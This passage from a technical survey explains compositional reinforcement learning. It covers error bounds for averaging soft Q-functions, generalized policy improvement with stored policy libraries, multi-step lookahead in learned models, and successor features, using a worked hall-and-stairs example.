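$$Q_C^{\pi_\Sigma}(s,a) \geq Q_C^*(s,a) - D^*(s,a), \qquad D(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\Sigma}\left[C^*(s',a') + D(s',a')\right],$$

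where $D^*$ is the value at which the recursion on the right settles.

$D^*$ is usually much larger than $C^*$. $C^*$ bounds the error in one value estimate, but the agent uses a new estimate at every step and can lose up to $C^*$ in value each time. $D^*$ sums these losses over future steps. Since $C^*$ is itself a sum over future steps, the divergence accumulates twice. With a discount of 0.9 and the same divergence in every state, each accumulation multiplies it by 9. The recursion for $C^*$ also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, while the recursion for $D^*$ follows the composed policy.

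The table gives both limits at temperature 1 and a discount of 0.9 for two actions that the components rank in opposite order in every state.

| First component / second component | Divergence | $C^*$, as published | $C^*$, with the half | $D^*$, as published | $D^*$, with the half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 / 0.4, 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.8, 0.2 / 0.2, 0.8 | 0.446 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 36 | 18 |
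| 0.99, 0.01 / 0.01, 0.99 | 3.23 | 29 | 14.5 | 262 | 131 |

These limits are meaningful only in comparison with a reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, forever. Pressing the first gives a reward of 1.386 (the logarithm of 4) for the first goal, and pressing the second gives the same reward for the second goal. Separate soft training for each goal at temperature 1 then produces exactly the 0.8 and 0.2 policies in the middle row. For each button, the average of the two Q-values is 15.18, while the optimal soft Q-value for the averaged reward is 13.17. The difference of 2.01 equals the halved $C^*$, so the bound would not hold in general with a coefficient smaller than one half.

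The bound on the loss is much looser. The composed policy presses each button half the time, which is optimal for the averaged reward, so the agent loses nothing. But $D^*$ would allow a loss of 36, or 18 with the factor of one half. Neither figure is useful, because no reward or entropy in this room is negative, so even the worst policy could lose no more than 13.17.

The two limits differ so much here because the average overestimates both buttons by the same amount, which does not affect the choice between them. The proof of Theorem 1 ignores this and counts the full error against the agent. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "likely quite loose", and use it mainly to draw the qualitative conclusion that composition should work better when the policies agree in the states the agent visits.

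### Deterministic policies

Two deterministic policies that choose different actions have zero overlap and therefore infinite divergence. If the agent can reach a state where this happens, both bounds become infinite. Haarnoja and colleagues infer that deterministic policies compose poorly. They also write that without the entropy term, the average has no guaranteed closeness to the optimal Q-function.

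That second claim turned out to be too pessimistic. The formulas above fix the temperature at 1. At another temperature $\alpha$, the error added at each step is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}d(s)$. As the temperature falls, the policies sharpen and the divergence grows without limit, but its product with the temperature approaches a finite number:

$$\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,d(s) \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_a Q_1^*(s,a) + \max_a Q_2^*(s,a) - \max_a\left(Q_1^*(s,a)+Q_2^*(s,a)\right)\right].$$

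This is the familiar overestimate from taking each component's maximum before adding. It is infinite only in the formula for a fixed temperature.

In *Will it Blend?*, Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) suspected that a similar guarantee held without entropy, but left the proof to later work. They tested the idea in a video game with colored shapes on a grid, averaging a Q-function for collecting any blue object with one for collecting any square to make an agent collect the blue square. This worked fairly well, although the averaged values had local peaks at the wrong objects, and the agent behaved suboptimally near the beige square.

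Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing proof in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They derive bounds on the optimal values and the agent's loss, with and without entropy, and obtain the 2018 bound on the soft average as a special case. Their bounds are finite for deterministic policies whenever the rewards are bounded.

Finite bounds can still be uninformative. In the hall with two exits, the separately optimized values of L and R for waiting add up to 1.8. The result of Adamczyk and colleagues puts the true value, which is 1.215, between 0 and 1.8. For the agent that acts on the sum and waits forever, the bound on the loss is 16.2, although the best possible return from the hall is only 1.35.

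### Averages and sums

Haarnoja and colleagues often describe adding Q-functions, but their theorem is about the average. The difference doesn't matter for a greedy agent, because halving every Q-value leaves the best action the same. It does change a soft agent's policy, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature, as Adamczyk and colleagues also note.

Suppose both components take an action with probability 0.8 and its only alternative with probability 0.2. Averaging their Q-functions leaves these probabilities unchanged. Adding the Q-functions and acting at the same temperature multiplies the two policies together. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, so the agent favors the first action more strongly than either component does.

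It also falls outside the theorem as stated. The average of two components trained at temperature 1 approximates the optimal soft values for the averaged reward at temperature 1. Twice that average approximates the optimal soft values for the summed reward, but at temperature 2. To keep the guarantee when acting on the summed reward of $K$ components at temperature $\alpha$, an engineer should therefore train each component at temperature $\alpha/K$.

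Without this adjustment, the summed estimate is wrong even when the components' policies are identical. Each soft Q-function includes a bonus for future entropy, so the sum of two counts that bonus twice, although the agent receives it only once. If both policies assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two actions, the divergence is zero, but the summed estimate is still too high by $-\log(0.8^2 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.39$ for each future step, before discounting.

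The choice between summing and averaging matters a good deal for a model in which each value is active only in its own contexts. Suppose nine of ten components give two actions equal Q-values in some state, while the tenth alone would give the first action a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. If the agent adds the Q-functions, the nine have no effect and it takes the first action 99% of the time. If it averages them at the same temperature, it takes the first action only 61% of the time, because averaging divides the tenth component's Q-values by ten, which makes the agent's choice more random.

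### Pushing a cylinder

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where a robot arm pushes a cylinder across a table. They trained separate components to push it to the left, middle or right ($x = -1$, 0 or 1) and to the bottom ($y = -1$). Each component's goal involves only one coordinate, so the soft policy for "left" should ideally scatter the cylinder along the whole line $x=-1$, whereas a deterministic policy would always push it to one arbitrary point on that line.

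They then combined "bottom" with each of the other three and compared the resulting policies with ones trained directly on the combined goal. They tested soft Q-learning and two standard methods without an entropy term. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a deterministic policy to maximize a learned Q-function. NAF (normalized advantage functions) restricts the Q-function to a quadratic in the action, so a formula gives the best action. The table shows the final distance from the cylinder to its target, with the reported spread.

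| Target | Training | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Direct | 0.11 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Bottom left | Composed | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.00 |
| Bottom middle | Direct | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.08 |
| Bottom middle | Composed | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Bottom right | Direct | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
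| Bottom right | Composed | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.21 |

Composition did at least as well as direct training in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was NAF at the bottom right, where composition almost tripled the error. Many of the differences are smaller than the spread, so they don't show that composition is better. A composed policy cannot beat the optimum, so where it did better than direct training, either the directly trained agent fell short of the optimum or the difference was noise.

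The saving in training was clearer. The composed agents needed no new experience, because the researchers reused the data from the separate components. Soft Q-learning and DDPG still required training a network to produce actions from the averaged Q-function, but this took almost no time. Learning the combined goal from scratch took orders of magnitude more updates, and soft Q-learning did not converge in a reasonable time when trained on the combined goal with only the old data.

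DDPG composed about as well as soft Q-learning and had the smaller error at the bottom right, even though its policies are deterministic and the 2018 bound therefore gives no finite limit. A likely reason is that the method averages Q-functions, not policies. DDPG's policy selects one action, but its Q-function still assigns values to the others, and in this task a push that helps in one coordinate needn't hurt in the other. Divergence between the policies may therefore be a poor measure of whether the Q-functions are compatible. The experiment doesn't test this, since Haarnoja and colleagues did not report the divergences or compare them with the errors.

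### Stacking around an obstacle

The second test used a real Sawyer robot arm with seven joints. Haarnoja and colleagues had trained it by soft Q-learning to press one Lego block onto another. It first succeeded after half an hour of training, and after two hours it succeeded in all 20 trials. They then put an obstacle in the way and trained a second component policy to avoid it. They ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place.

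| Policy | Successful stacking | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance alone | 0% | Brought the block close to its target but never attached it |
| Stacking alone | 30% | Hit the obstacle every time |
| Combined | 100% | Avoided the obstacle and attached the block |

Neither component could do the task reliably, but the combination succeeded in all ten hardware trials without being trained on the joint task. With only ten trials, however, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to about 70%.

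The components were also well matched. The avoidance component's reward included moving towards the target block and lacked only the extra term needed for the final insertion. So both components favored roughly the same destination and disagreed mainly about the route, which is the favorable case according to the theory. Haarnoja and colleagues did not try composing DDPG components on the robot, so the Lego result cannot show that the entropy term was necessary.

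### Work since 2018

Haarnoja and colleagues ended by asking whether someone could derive a correction for the averaged Q-function. Hunt and colleagues derived one within the year and also found that plain averaging works well for compatible goals but badly for conflicting ones.

Adamczyk and colleagues extended the theory to many ways of combining rewards. They also provide bounds for component values that are only approximately right, as is normal with neural networks. During training, they penalize a network when its estimates fall outside the bounds. In a small maze, this eliminated violations sooner than the other methods they tried. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) starts from the more general fact that the gap between the optimal soft Q-function and any estimate of it is itself an optimal value function for a suitable reward, a pattern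 that includes the adversary behind $C^*$.

In *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, Urain, Li and colleagues (2021) multiply robot policies together and take the most probable action. They work out how the error of the averaged Q-function depends on the planning horizon. If only one step remains, the average is exact, because there are no later choices on which the components could differ. Each further step can add to the error, so they expect the method to do worse in tasks that need long-range planning.

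The components of Urain and colleagues also behave much like context-bound values, although the exponents in their product stay constant. The obstacle component favours no acceleration over another until the robot is near an obstacle and moving towards it, and then it rules out those that don't brake hard enough. The target component favours a narrower range of accelerations as the robot approaches the target, which increases its influence there. The researchers wrote these components by hand and chose the distance at which the obstacle begins to matter, so their system shows that a product of policies can represent such switching, but not whether training would produce it.

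## Generalized policy improvement: the guarantee and its error terms

A sum of separately optimized values goes wrong when it credits the agent with several futures at once, such as leaving the hall by both side exits. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, take a maximum instead, and they take it over policies, not goals. Their agent keeps a policy library, a store of policies learned for earlier tasks. On a new task, it works out how well each stored policy $\pi_i$ would do there. This gives one action-value function $Q^{\pi_i}$ per policy, and the agent acts by the rule

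$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement, or GPI. For each action, the inner maximum finds the stored policy with the highest expected return after that action, and the outer maximum picks the action for which that return is highest. The agent repeats this choice in every state, so it may rely on a different policy at each step. An older method by Neville Mehta and colleagues chose one stored policy at the start and followed it throughout. With only one stored policy, GPI is ordinary greedy improvement.

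The theorem allows for errors in the values. Suppose the agent has an estimate $\tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every state, every action and every stored policy. If it applies the rule to these estimates, then for all $s$ and $a$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact values, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the agent does at least as well as every policy in its library from every state. This is a stronger result than matching whichever policy is best from the starting state. If one stored policy is good in the east wing of a building and another in the west wing, the agent does at least as well in each wing as the policy that is good there.

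The guarantee holds for any stored policies, and *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) restates it for any reward function. Rewards of a special form matter only because they allow successor features to be used to re-evaluate old policies on a new task with little computation.

### Why the maximum is safe

The proof is short when the values are exact. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a) = \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best single stored policy from then on. The agent can switch between stored policies at every step, so $Q_{\max}$ is generally not the value function of its policy, or of any other. The proof shows that switching never lowers the agent's expected return below $Q_{\max}$.

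Take one backup of $Q_{\max}$ under the agent's policy $\pi$, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted $Q_{\max}$ of the action that $\pi$ takes next. For any stored policy $\pi_i$,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\max}(s',\pi(s'))\right] = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{b} Q_{\max}(s',b)\right] \geq r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

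The left equality is the GPI rule, since $\pi$ picks the action with the largest $Q_{\max}$. The inequality holds because a maximum over all actions and all stored policies is at least as large as one policy's value for its own next action. The right equality is the recursive definition of $Q^{\pi_i}$.

This is true of every stored policy, so the backup is at least $Q_{\max}$. Backups preserve order, so each further backup is at least as large as the one before it. Repeated backups under $\pi$ converge to $Q^{\pi}$, so $Q^{\pi}$ is at least $Q_{\max}$.

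The right-hand equality is also the step that requires a common reward. The $r(s,a)$ in it is the present task's reward, and adding the discounted future value gives $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ only if $Q^{\pi_i}$ is defined for that same reward. An agent that took the maximum over old values, each based on its own old task's reward, would lose the guarantee. Suppose that in the hall L keeps its weight of 1 while R's weight drops to 0.1. The right exit is still worth 1 under R's old values, the same as the left one, so the agent might leave on the right and collect 0.1, although its library contains a policy that earns 1. If the values are computed for the present reward, the right exit is worth 0.1 and the agent goes left.

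The environment must also stay the same, an assumption that is easy to break when the environment includes other agents. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) considers several cooperating agents, each with its own library of policies. The value of a stored policy then depends on the teammates' behavior, which changes when their objectives do. The paper proposes adding the teammates' situation as an input to each agent's forecasts, so that the forecasts remain valid as those objectives change.

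With a common reward, taking the maximum avoids the error of summing separately optimized values. In the hall, with both weights at 1, the sum scored waiting at 1.8, while GPI scores it at 0.9. An agent that waits and then follows L's policy leaves on the left and collects 1 one step late, for a return of 0.9, and following R's policy gives the same return on the right. The agent could achieve either return, so it could also achieve their maximum. GPI removes the attractor because it scores leaving immediately at 1, higher than waiting.

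It also means that the entries in the library are ways of behaving, not competing values, and the agent scores them all by the total reward. The weights in that reward set how much L matters relative to R before the agent takes any maximum. Modeling an agent with several values would therefore require putting those values into the weights rather than the library.

### The hall again: a floor, not an optimum

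Suppose the library holds two policies, one optimal for L alone and one for R alone. In the hall, each leaves by its favorite exit. On the landing, each climbs back up, because 0.9 from the favorite exit is better for its own goal than 0.75 from the lower one. Valued on the total reward, the two policies give the same numbers everywhere:

| Place | Action | Value under either stored policy | Optimal value |
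|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Left exit | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | Right exit | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | Wait | 0.9 | 1.215 |
| Hall | Step down | 0.81 | 1.35 |
| Landing | Return | 0.9 | 1.215 |
| Landing | Wait | 0.81 | 1.35 |
| Landing | Lower exit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that starts on the landing takes the lower exit because that exit scores 1.5. Both stored policies would have climbed the stairs and earned 0.9. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) notes that, in general, GPI may choose an action that no policy in the library would choose in that state. So GPI can find a compromise action, at least when the reward follows immediately.

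In the hall, a side exit scores 1 and the step down scores 0.81, so the agent leaves by a side exit and earns 1. The theorem holds, since neither stored policy earns more than 1 from the hall, but the agent could have earned 1.35.

The agent would take the lower exit if it ever reached the landing. But it values stepping down as if it would then follow a stored policy, and both stored policies climb straight back up. As with ordinary greedy improvement, the agent would find the stairs after a second round of evaluation, but repeating this loop requires new learning for every task. Barreto and colleagues remark that their theorem adds little within such a loop, because the latest policy is at least as good as all the earlier ones and the agent could discard the others.

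Adding one stored policy that takes the lower exit from the landing would be enough to fix the hall example, even if that policy were useless everywhere else. The guarantee gives a lower bound on performance, and that bound depends on which policies are in the library. Barreto and colleagues use a further theorem to bound how far the agent might be from the optimum, based on the distance between the new task and the old ones.

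### When the values are estimates

The rest of the proof allows each estimate to be off by up to $\varepsilon$. The largest estimate, $\tilde{Q}_{\max}$, is then within $\varepsilon$ of the largest true value, $Q_{\max}$. The agent's policy $\pi$ now picks the action with the largest estimate. The same steps applied to $\tilde{Q}_{\max}$ introduce one discounted error, so a backup of $\tilde{Q}_{\max}$ under $\pi$ is at least $Q_{\max} - \gamma\varepsilon$. Since $Q_{\max}$ is at least $\tilde{Q}_{\max} - \varepsilon$, the backup is also at least $\tilde{Q}_{\max} - (1+\gamma)\varepsilon$.

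Each backup can therefore lower the estimate by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, discounted once more each time. Adding up these losses over all future steps gives $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and converting the estimate back into true values costs another $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 2 at a discount of 0.9 and 20 at a discount of 0.99. Returns in the hall range from 0 to 1.35, so a penalty of 2 makes the guarantee uninformative by lowering the guaranteed minimum return to $-1$, below the worst possible return.

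Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent with a single policy incurs the same penalty, so the penalty does not come from using a library. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the classic single-policy result, due to Singh and Yee (1994), as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The extra $\gamma$ appears because their $\varepsilon$ is an error in the value of the next state, which the agent discounts by one step before comparing actions. According to the survey, at a discount of 0.99, a 1% error in the values allows an error of up to 198% in the policy's value.

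The hall example shows that the worst case can happen. The true scores are 1 for either side exit and 0.9 for waiting. Suppose the agent underestimates both exits by slightly more than 0.05 and overestimates waiting by the same amount. Waiting now looks best, so the agent waits forever. Its return falls from 1 to 0, a loss equal to the bound for errors of 0.05, $2 \times 0.05/(1-0.9) = 1$. At a discount of 0.99, errors of just over 0.005 would cause the same loss, because waiting one step then lowers the return by only 0.01. With a longer horizon, a single bad action lowers the return by less, so a smaller error can make that action look best.

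So the guarantee is only as useful as what is known about $\varepsilon$, which is hard to determine for a neural network. Training reduces the network's average error over the states in its data, but the theorem requires the largest error over all states, actions and stored policies. These are too many to check one by one when the states are camera images or joint angles. The requirement can be weakened a little, because the proof uses only the errors in states that the combined agent reaches. But nobody knows in advance which states those are, and they may include ones that the stored policies never visited.

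Some methods have a provable error bound. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) derives one that holds for all states and actions at once with high probability. The bound applies to the estimates that the paper constructs from observations in the old and new environments, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of an arbitrary network.

A network can perform well in training and still fail under GPI. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) describes a network that learns successor features for use with GPI. A variant that estimated each quantity as a single number, instead of through a set of categories, performed perfectly in training but terribly under GPI. One plausible reason is that following one policy requires only the right ranking of actions under that policy, while GPI also compares values across policies.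 A policy whose values are all too high by the same amount still ranks its own actions correctly, but it can win every comparison with other policies.

This is an example of a general weakness of taking a maximum, which favors inflated estimates. Suppose ten stored policies have the same true value for some action, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will be too high by about 0.15 on average. With a hundred policies, the figure is about 0.25. Adding a policy to the library can never lower the floor if the values are exact, but if they are estimated, each new policy adds another chance that an overestimate will determine the agent's action. In the hall, the agent will wait forever if the estimate for any policy in the library puts the value of waiting more than 0.1 too high.

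Barreto and colleagues were aware of this problem, and in their experiments the agent kept updating the forecasts of whichever stored policy had just supplied the maximum, so that an inflated value would not last. An agent stuck in the hall would see that waiting brings no reward and lower its estimate. This is a sensible repair, but it requires further learning on the new task, and much of GPI's appeal is that its guarantee holds before any such learning.

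Constrained GPI, a 2022 method by Kim and colleagues, is meant to avoid that learning. It computes lower and upper bounds on the optimal values for the new task and uses them to constrain implausible estimates. The bounds depend on the estimated values for the old tasks, so errors in those estimates can still affect the result.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

The missed stairs and the fragile estimates have a common remedy, which is to plan a few steps before trusting the library. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models*, give the agent a learned model of its environment in addition to its stored policies. The agent searches $h$ steps ahead in the model, free to try any actions it likes, and uses the library's values only to score the places where the search ends. Starting from $G_0 = Q_{\max}$, the score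 is

$$G_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} G_{h-1}(s',a')\right].$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $G_h$ and then searches again from the next state. With $h=0$ this is plain GPI, and as $h$ grows it approaches full planning, in which the library no longer matters.

One step of lookahead is enough in the hall. Stepping down leads to the landing, where the best available score is 1.5 for the lower exit, so $G_1$ for stepping down is $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. Waiting scores 0.9 and each side exit scores 1, so the agent goes down the stairs and earns the optimal return. Plain GPI stayed upstairs with the same two stored policies because it evaluates only one freely chosen action before following a stored policy, while the lookahead evaluates two.

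How many steps ahead the agent must search depends on the building. If the stairs had a second landing halfway down, the lower exit would be worth $0.81 \times 1.5 = 1.215$ from the hall, still more than a side exit. One step of lookahead would reach only the upper landing, where both stored policies turn back, so stepping down would score 0.81. The agent would therefore need to search two steps ahead.

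With exact values and a perfect model, looking further ahead never lowers the floor. The chain of inequalities in the proof of the GPI theorem also shows that $G_1$ is at least $G_0$, and the same argument repeats at every further step. For imperfect values and an imperfect model, Alegre and colleagues prove that the resulting policy $\pi_h$ satisfies

$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) \;\geq\; G_h(s,a) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\gamma^h \varepsilon + \frac{1-\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_r + \gamma\,\varepsilon_p\, v_{\max}\right)\right].$$

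Here $G_h$ is the score with exact values and a true model, $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the model's rewards, and $v_{\max}$ is the size of the largest optimal value. The term $\varepsilon_p$ is the worst-case sum, over all possible next states, of the errors in the predicted probabilities. The library's error is multiplied by $\gamma^h$ because the agent uses the library only $h$ steps into the future, but the model adds some error at every simulated step.

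Alegre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The square bracket is a weighted average of the library's error $\varepsilon$, with weight $\gamma^h$, and $(\varepsilon_r + \gamma\varepsilon_p v_{\max})/(1-\gamma)$, the bound on the error from planning in the model alone, with weight $1-\gamma^h$. Looking further ahead shifts weight from $\varepsilon$ to the model's bound, so the penalty falls steadily with $h$ if that bound is smaller than $\varepsilon$ and rises steadily if it is larger.

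The table gives the penalty for the hall, where $v_{\max}$ is 1.5, with a discount of 0.9, a value error of 0.1 and no error in the model's rewards.

| Steps of lookahead | Perfect model | $\varepsilon_p = 0.005$ | $\varepsilon_p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GPI) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.73 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 2.46 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.35 | 2.70 |

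The penalty improves only if the model is very accurate. When the library's values have an error of 0.1, the model's probabilities can be off by no more than about 0.007 in total. But the bound also depends on the score $G_h$, which rises with lookahead. In the hall, one step of lookahead raises the score for stepping down from 0.81 to 1.35. An agent may therefore gain a great deal from a model that makes the penalty slightly worse.

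Model errors can make the agent miss the stairs. If its model wrongly predicted that they led back into the hall, stepping down would score 0.9 and the agent would leave by a side exit as before. Such errors are most likely where lookahead is most useful. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reports that a learned model's measured error grew as the agent's policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. In their larger experiments, Alegre and colleagues trained the model on experience collected while the agent was learning its library. An agent that had learned only L and R would have gone downstairs mostly by accident, so its model would have little data from there.

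### Tests of multi-step GPI

Alegre and colleagues compared their method with plain GPI and with a planner that uses the same kind of model but no library values at the end of its search. In each test, the agent learned one policy per reward feature and then faced new mixtures of those features without further training. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds.

In a simple world of four rooms, the agent collects objects of three types, and a tenth of its moves go in a random direction. Its return on the new tasks rose consistently with more lookahead steps, up to the maximum of ten. Two steps with the library of stored policies did as well as twenty without it. This is good evidence that the stored policies help the planning, since the two agents differ only in how they score the end of the search.

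The researchers then added random noise to the stored forecasts, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Plain GPI failed badly at every level, but with enough lookahead the agent nearly matched its noise-free performance. This is consistent with the $\gamma^h$ factor in the bound. Independent noise is probably an easier test than a network's own errors, which neighboring states often share, because searching a few steps into a region won't reveal an error if the whole region is overestimated.

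The other two tests used neural networks for the forecasts and for the model. In one, a simulated two-jointed arm moved towards or away from four targets, and in the other, a robot arm pushed a block around a table. The new tasks included many negative weights, so the agent often had to avoid what it had learned to approach. Multi-step GPI did better than plain GPI in both tests. In the pushing task, planning five steps ahead with the library also did better than planning fifteen steps ahead without it. Constrained GPI did not significantly improve on a version of plain GPI that also included the network's policy for the new task.

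Performance on the pushing task also dipped slightly at intermediate search depths, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to errors in the model, but it stayed above that of plain GPI at every depth. The main drawback they acknowledge is the extra computation, because a deep search has to consider many more states.

### Planning over whole policies

*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) keeps the library but lets the agent consider plans that switch from one stored policy to another, whereas plain GPI considers committing to a single one. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to large sets of policies and long tasks in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*.

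Given a state, an action and a policy, the model samples a state the agent might reach after following that policy for a random number of steps, rather than predicting the next state. The agent can chain these predictions to estimate the value of following several policies in sequence. At every step, it switches to the next policy in the sequence with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is always 1, this is ordinary planning over single actions. If the agent freely chooses its first action and then follows one policy without switching, this is GPI.

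Farebrother and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, an ant-like walker that navigated mazes and an arm that rearranged up to four cubes. The stored policies had learned from fixed datasets to reach particular target states. In the largest maze, the best stored policy succeeded 42% of the time when given only the final goal, and planning over sequences raised this to 79%. On the long tasks, planning over sequences did 89% better than GPI on average, in relative terms, and about three times as well as planning over single actions.

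The GPI in that comparison was restricted to actions that at least one stored policy would take. On the landing in the hall, an agent limited in this way would climb back up, whereas the rule of Barreto and colleagues takes the lower exit. With many target states to choose from, the stored policies probably covered a good range of actions anyway, so the restriction may not account for much of the gap.

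Policies trained by simple imitation rearranged two cubes only 15% of the time on their own but 97% of the time as parts of a plan, outperforming policies that had done much better alone. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that a policy's performance on its own reveals little about how well it will combine with others, which matters when choosing policies for a library.

Planning over policies and planning over actions also have different limits. Farebrother and colleagues can plan much further ahead, because each policy in their sequences can run for 50 to 100 steps, whereas Alegre and colleagues searched at most ten. But a sequence of policies can only combine behavior that some stored policy already has. In the hall, neither L's policy nor R's ever takes the lower exit. After stepping down, the agent ends up back in the hall however it switches between them, so stepping down scores at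 most 0.81 and the agent leaves by a side exit instead. Searching over actions finds the stairs in one step of search.

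## Successor features: valuing old policies under new priorities

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) needs the value of every stored policy on the current task. Barreto and colleagues point out that if an agent had to re-evaluate each policy from scratch, it might do better to learn the new task directly. Their method avoids this problem by storing, for each policy, a forecast that doesn't depend on the reward. When priorities change, the agent can then revalue every policy with a little arithmetic.

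### From feature totals to values

The method assumes that the reward is linear in a set of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s').$$

The features $\phi$ record what happens in one step, such as picking up an object of a certain type. The priority weights $w$ set how much each feature is currently worth. Barreto and colleagues give two examples of changing priorities. An animal values food and water more or less as its hunger and thirst change, and a factory's product prices vary while its production line stays the same.

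Substituting this reward into the definition of the action value gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right]^\top w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w.$$

The vector of successor features, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Successor features generalize Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, a forecast of how often the agent will visit each state.

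If each feature is one component's reward, the entries of $\psi^\pi$ are component values, and this is the same identity as for jointly trained components. As before, it holds only if the weights stay fixed throughout an episode. But here the agent keeps a separate $\psi$ for each policy in its library and can later apply any weights to each one.

Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation,

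$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right],$$

in which the features take the place of the reward. The agent can therefore learn them with any standard method for learning values, and it doesn't need a reward to do so.

In the hall with two exits, the two features are the reward for L and the reward for R. The library again contains one policy optimal for L alone and one optimal for R alone. The last two columns of the table give the higher of the two policies' values, first with equal weights and then with R's weight reduced to 0.2.

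| Place | Action | $\psi$ under L's policy | $\psi$ under R's policy | Value at $w=(1,1)$ | Value at $w=(1,0.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Left exit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | Right exit | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hall | Wait | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hall | Step down | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Landing | Return | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
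| Landing | Wait | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Landing | Lower exit | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With weights of 1 and 0.2, the agent leaves the hall by the left exit and earns 1. This is optimal because taking the stairs is now worth only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. On the landing, taking the lower exit and going back up are both optimal, each worth 0.9.

The stairs become the best choice once R's weight rises above about 0.48, but an agent with this library won't take them at any positive weights. Changing the weights revalues the outcomes the agent has forecast but can't add the outcome of a policy outside the library.

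### How far the new priorities are from the old ones

The GPI theorem compares the agent only with its own library. A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues compares it with the optimal policy for the new task. Suppose each stored policy $\pi_j$ is optimal for some weights $w_j$, and every value estimate on the new task $w$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Then the agent's policy $\pi$ satisfies

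$$Q^*_w(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\right),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector.

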